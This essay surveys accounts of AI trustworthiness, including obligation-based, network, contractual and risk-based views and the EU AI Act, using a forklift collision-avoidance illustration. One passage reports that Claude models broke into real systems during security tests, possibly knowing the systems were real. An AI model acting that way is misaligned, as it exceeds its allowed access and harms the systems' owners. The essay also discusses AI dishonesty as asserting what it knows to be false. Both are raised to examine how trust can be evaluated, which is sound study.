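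It is also unclear what follows when a system has no obligation. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi quotes an earlier paper by Kelp and Simion, who say that trustworthiness "doesn't enter the picture" when a woman buys coffee at the same shop every morning though she has no obligation to. By that rule, the recommender would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy about conspiracy theories, which wouldn't help the viewer. Separating "trustworthy to do X" from "trustworthy" therefore answers the objection only when people say what X is, which they seldom do in advertisements.

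Nyrup's alternative, as Kelp and Simion describe it, is to base an AI system's obligations on the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. They object that recommending watchable videos may be a social practice. If the theory counts only beneficial practices, the recommender may not belong to one, so the theory would not cover it. If moral norms apply because the system plays a human role, they would also apply to factory machines that replaced workers. This last objection seems weaker, because an inspector can judge a machine by its effects on people without supposing that the machine has moral duties.

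### Reliable machines, trustworthy people

Fei Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defends goodwill as a necessary condition. Song describes trustworthy AI as a network that includes the technology, its designers, the company, and legal and social institutions, in which the technology has to be reliable and the people and organisations have to be trustworthy.

If trust is the kind of reliance that someone can betray, and machines can be trustworthy, then machines can betray people. This sounds wrong, but Kelp and Simion are willing to accept it for AI systems. They argue that betrayal requires an expectation about what someone ought to do, and they illustrate this with an example from Hawley. A colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work leads others to expect them, but has no duty to bring them, so nobody is entitled to feel betrayed on the day there are none. Kelp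 and Simion think a machine's function does create expectations about what the machine ought to do.

They also appeal to ordinary speech, since people say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's battered one. This shows that people use the word "trust" for machines, but not that they mean the same thing by it as when they trust a friend. Their better argument is practical. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, but patients who don't trust those systems may refuse to rely on them, and telling these patients that the system is "merely reliable" is unlikely to help.

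Kelp and Simion argue against the network account that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. That is a serious problem if Song's two conditions are meant to be sufficient, but they are still worth checking. In the forklift illustration, two devices could have identical test results even though one maker reports every miss and the other hides complaints. The pickers would have good reason to prefer the first maker's device, because someone has to decide what to do about the next fault. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since revisited the network account in *Beyond the algorithm*.

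### What a function demands, and when

Choi asks why a function should create an obligation at all. If a bioengineer created a woman whose mind was set on navigating vehicles, and she had survived because she did it well, she would have something like a design function and a history of success, but she wouldn't be obliged to navigate for anyone. It is unclear, then, why the same facts should create an obligation for a satellite navigation system.

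Kelp and Simion reply that having a function doesn't oblige a system to fulfil it in all circumstances. A navigation system that nobody installs in a car breaks no obligation, because it is only obliged to guide people correctly "when functioning normally in normal conditions".

This narrows the obligation without explaining where it comes from, and it doesn't address the engineered woman. A defender could say that "ought" has a thin meaning here, as in "a heart ought to pump blood", and that she ought to navigate only in this sense, which gives nobody a claim on her. Carter grants Simion and Kelp roughly this much. But a thin obligation is just a standard of correct working, so a trustworthy machine would be one that reliably works correctly. That is a good goal for an engineer, but it leaves little of what was supposed to distinguish trust from reliance.

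The clause about normal conditions matters more in practice. In the forklift illustration, the new shelves near the floor made people crouch more often, so an unchanged device injured more of them. Whether the device is still trustworthy depends on what "normal" means. If it means the conditions in which such devices proved useful, and those warehouses had high shelves, the device has broken no obligation and can remain trustworthy even though it injures more people. If it means the usual conditions, the low shelves eventually become normal, and the device stops being trustworthy at a point nobody could identify.

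Kelp and Simion also require a disposition to function normally, so the clause doesn't excuse a device whose chip slows down on ordinary summer afternoons.

An operational design domain serves the same purpose as the clause, but it states the conditions in writing. A picker can't check whether a warehouse is "normal" but could check it against a stated limit of 0.5% crouching. The clause also doesn't require the device to warn anyone when conditions stop being normal. The maker would have to make that warning one of the device's functions by adding a monitor and testing it.

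### Naming the contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define a model as trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C, which avoids the question of where obligations come from. A contract is any stated expectation about the model's behaviour, such as accuracy or equal treatment, and includes the context of use. A person trusts the model to maintain C if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to its actions. Someone who sees no risk therefore isn't trusting the model in this sense.

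Jacovi and colleagues insist that people discussing trust in AI make the contract explicit. The recommender is trustworthy under the contract "keep me watching" but not under "avoid misleading me", and when the contract is explicit, a viewer can see which one the company is offering. Testers also know what evidence to collect. For a contract not to discriminate, a comparison of error rates between racial groups is relevant, but a high average score is not.

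They also separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so changing the system's real ability should change how much people trust it. A polished interface can lead people to trust a weak model, but that trust is unwarranted because it would survive any loss of accuracy. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again.

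In the forklift illustration, this experiment would probably show that pickers' trust hardly depends on whether the device meets its target, if that trust comes only from watching trucks stop. If 20 pickers share the 10,000 encounters a year equally, each has 500. At the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a picker would experience a miss about once in 20 years. If the device became ten times worse, it would be about once in two years, so most pickers would notice nothing for months. Trust based on published test results would respond much faster, provided the maker repeated the tests.

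A named contract can still be a bad one, since a maker could promise braking for upright adults only, and the pickers may never have seen the contract or agreed to it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust need not be appropriate, since people's beliefs about a system may have nothing to do with how trustworthy it is. Jacovi and colleagues' tests also assume that the test data represent real use, that the score measures what the contract promises, and that conditions change very little after testing, which would not be true with the new shelves.

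A later paper, *Trust in AI* (2022), replaces "capable of maintaining" with a score, which is the subjective likelihood that the model will succeed on the contract, given evidence of its behaviour. The earlier forklift device, with a 90% chance of being good, would score about 99.4% on the contract "misses no more than 1 in 10,000" after 3,000 encounters without a miss. The paper recommends combining the score with an analysis of the consequences to decide how closely people should supervise the system. A score of 99.4% might be enough to let a chatbot answer emails unsupervised, but the pickers may reasonably want the drivers to keep watching the aisle.

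### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The EU AI Act connects trustworthiness to risk. Article 1 of the final law, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission's original proposal conflated being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. The proposal banned AI practices with unacceptable risks, required the remaining risk of high-risk systems to be acceptable, and relied on conformity assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

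Laux and colleagues find three problems with this. First, someone has to judge what is acceptable, and the proposal mostly gave that job to the developers, who want to sell the system. (The draft risk standard also leaves providers to set their own acceptability criteria.) Second, the people affected by an AI system's decisions had no defined role. Third, a line between acceptable and unacceptable turns trustworthiness into a fixed label, whereas Laux and colleagues think developers and institutions have to maintain it through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

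They also doubt that the law will produce the trust it aims for. Earlier research found a strong correlation between people's trust in institutions and how acceptable they find a technology's risks, but it is unclear which causes the other. If trust in institutions makes risks seem acceptable, people will have to trust the Act before it can help. If acceptable risks create trust, the public's view of those risks matters, and it may differ greatly from the view of the experts who assess them.

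Attempts to appear trustworthy can backfire. When the UK required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Groups that institutions have treated badly may also have good reason to distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else.

The correlations concern trust, not trustworthiness, so they can show that a label may fail to reassure people, but they can't show that acceptable risk is the wrong standard. The review also covers only AI in the public sector, where citizens often can't refuse a service. A picker who could lose a job by refusing to work near the forklifts is in a similar position, unlike someone choosing a music app. The objection about who judges the risk doesn't depend on the correlations and seems the strongest of the three. The duties the final Act imposes after release partly answer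 the objection about fixed labels.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* can be used to defend the view that a system is trustworthy if it meets its goals. It interprets the Act as a way of producing proxies, which are signs people can rely on instead of checking a system themselves. A system's risk determines which checks it needs, and the CE mark shows that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. Regulators oversee the certification, so relying on the mark also means relying on accountable people.

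This is a good defence because nobody on the warehouse floor can run a test of 30,000 encounters. People rely every day on lift inspections they have never read. A law that waited for everyone to agree on what trust means would protect no one in the meantime, whereas inspectors can enforce a limit on risk. But the proxy is only as reliable as the check behind it, and most providers of high-risk systems outside product-safety law will assess themselves. It would be fairer to present the mark as a minimum, showing that someone has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and let the people who bear that risk ask for more.

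### What a driving test assumes

The contractual account and the AI Act both judge a system largely by what it does. Sifakis argues that this isn't enough for agents that plan and make decisions. Besides behavioural properties such as safety and performance, these agents have cognitive properties, which concern what they know and how they use that knowledge.

An AI system could pass a standard driving test without being a trustworthy driver. Examiners need to observe only a short drive because they assume that a human who passes also has a mental model of the world, understands the rules and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. An AI system that passes has shown only that it can produce the right outputs on that route. Medical examinations have the same weakness, since they don't test the empathy and judgement that patients expect from a doctor.

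Sifakis uses logic to show what observation leaves out. An agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

which means that x asserts p while its own knowledge represents p as false. An observer can record the first half, but needs access to the agent's knowledge to establish the second. The same applies to an agent that runs a red light, which may not know the rule or may know it and give priority to something else.

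Engineers often test the hardest situations and assume that a system that handles those will handle easier ones. According to Sifakis, simulations show that this assumption doesn't reliably hold for AI driving systems, which may cross a complex junction but fail at a simpler one. If so, passing the hardest tests is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than engineers often assume.

For the forklift device, behaviour is nearly all that matters. A person in the aisle needs the truck to stop, whether or not the camera understands what a person is. Knowing how the model works internally would still be useful if it helped to predict failures in untested situations, but it would be evidence about behaviour, not a separate requirement.

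The case is stronger for agents with many possible actions. When Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, observers could not tell from the models' actions alone whether they had failed to notice that the systems were real or had noticed and carried on. The remedy depends on which happened, because better information about the network would help only a model that hadn't noticed.

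Sifakis concludes that people should not deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can establish both kinds of property. That seems too strict. It could rule out a driverless car service like Waymo's because nobody can fully inspect its reasoning, even though it has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A long record of good performance in stated conditions can justify relying on a system in those conditions, though not in others.

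Sifakis's point about responsibility is harder to dispute. Human drivers know they can lose their licence or their freedom. Switching off a machine or giving it a bad score doesn't punish it in that sense, so the people and organisations that build, deploy and operate it have to remain answerable for any harm it causes. A claim that a system is trustworthy should therefore name them.

### Five questions for anyone who uses the word

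A buyer, a regulator or a picker can question a claim without first settling these disputes. The table contains one answer that shouldn't satisfy anyone and another that people can check.

| Question | Poor answer | Answer that people can check (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose goals does the system meet? | "Our design specification" | Goals that the maker agreed with the manager and the pickers, with a record of who asked for what and who refused it |
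| In which conditions? | "Normal use" | Trucks at up to 3 m/s, floors that allow braking of at least 1.5 m/s², and crouching people in about 0.5% of encounters |
| What risk remains? | "As little as possible" | About 0.1 serious injuries a year from missed people and 0.025 from falling loads |
| Who bears it? | "Users" | For missed people, 20 pickers, each with about a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury a year, and a separate miss rate for each posture |
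| When does someone check? | "Before release" | A test of 30,000 encounters before release and after every model update, a brake test every shift and a count of crouching people every week |

The answers to the first and fourth questions often name different people. In the illustration, the manager gets faster deliveries and the maker gets paid, but the pickers are the ones injured. The pickers should therefore see all five answers before the trucks start moving, and be able to stop them if an answer turns out to be false.
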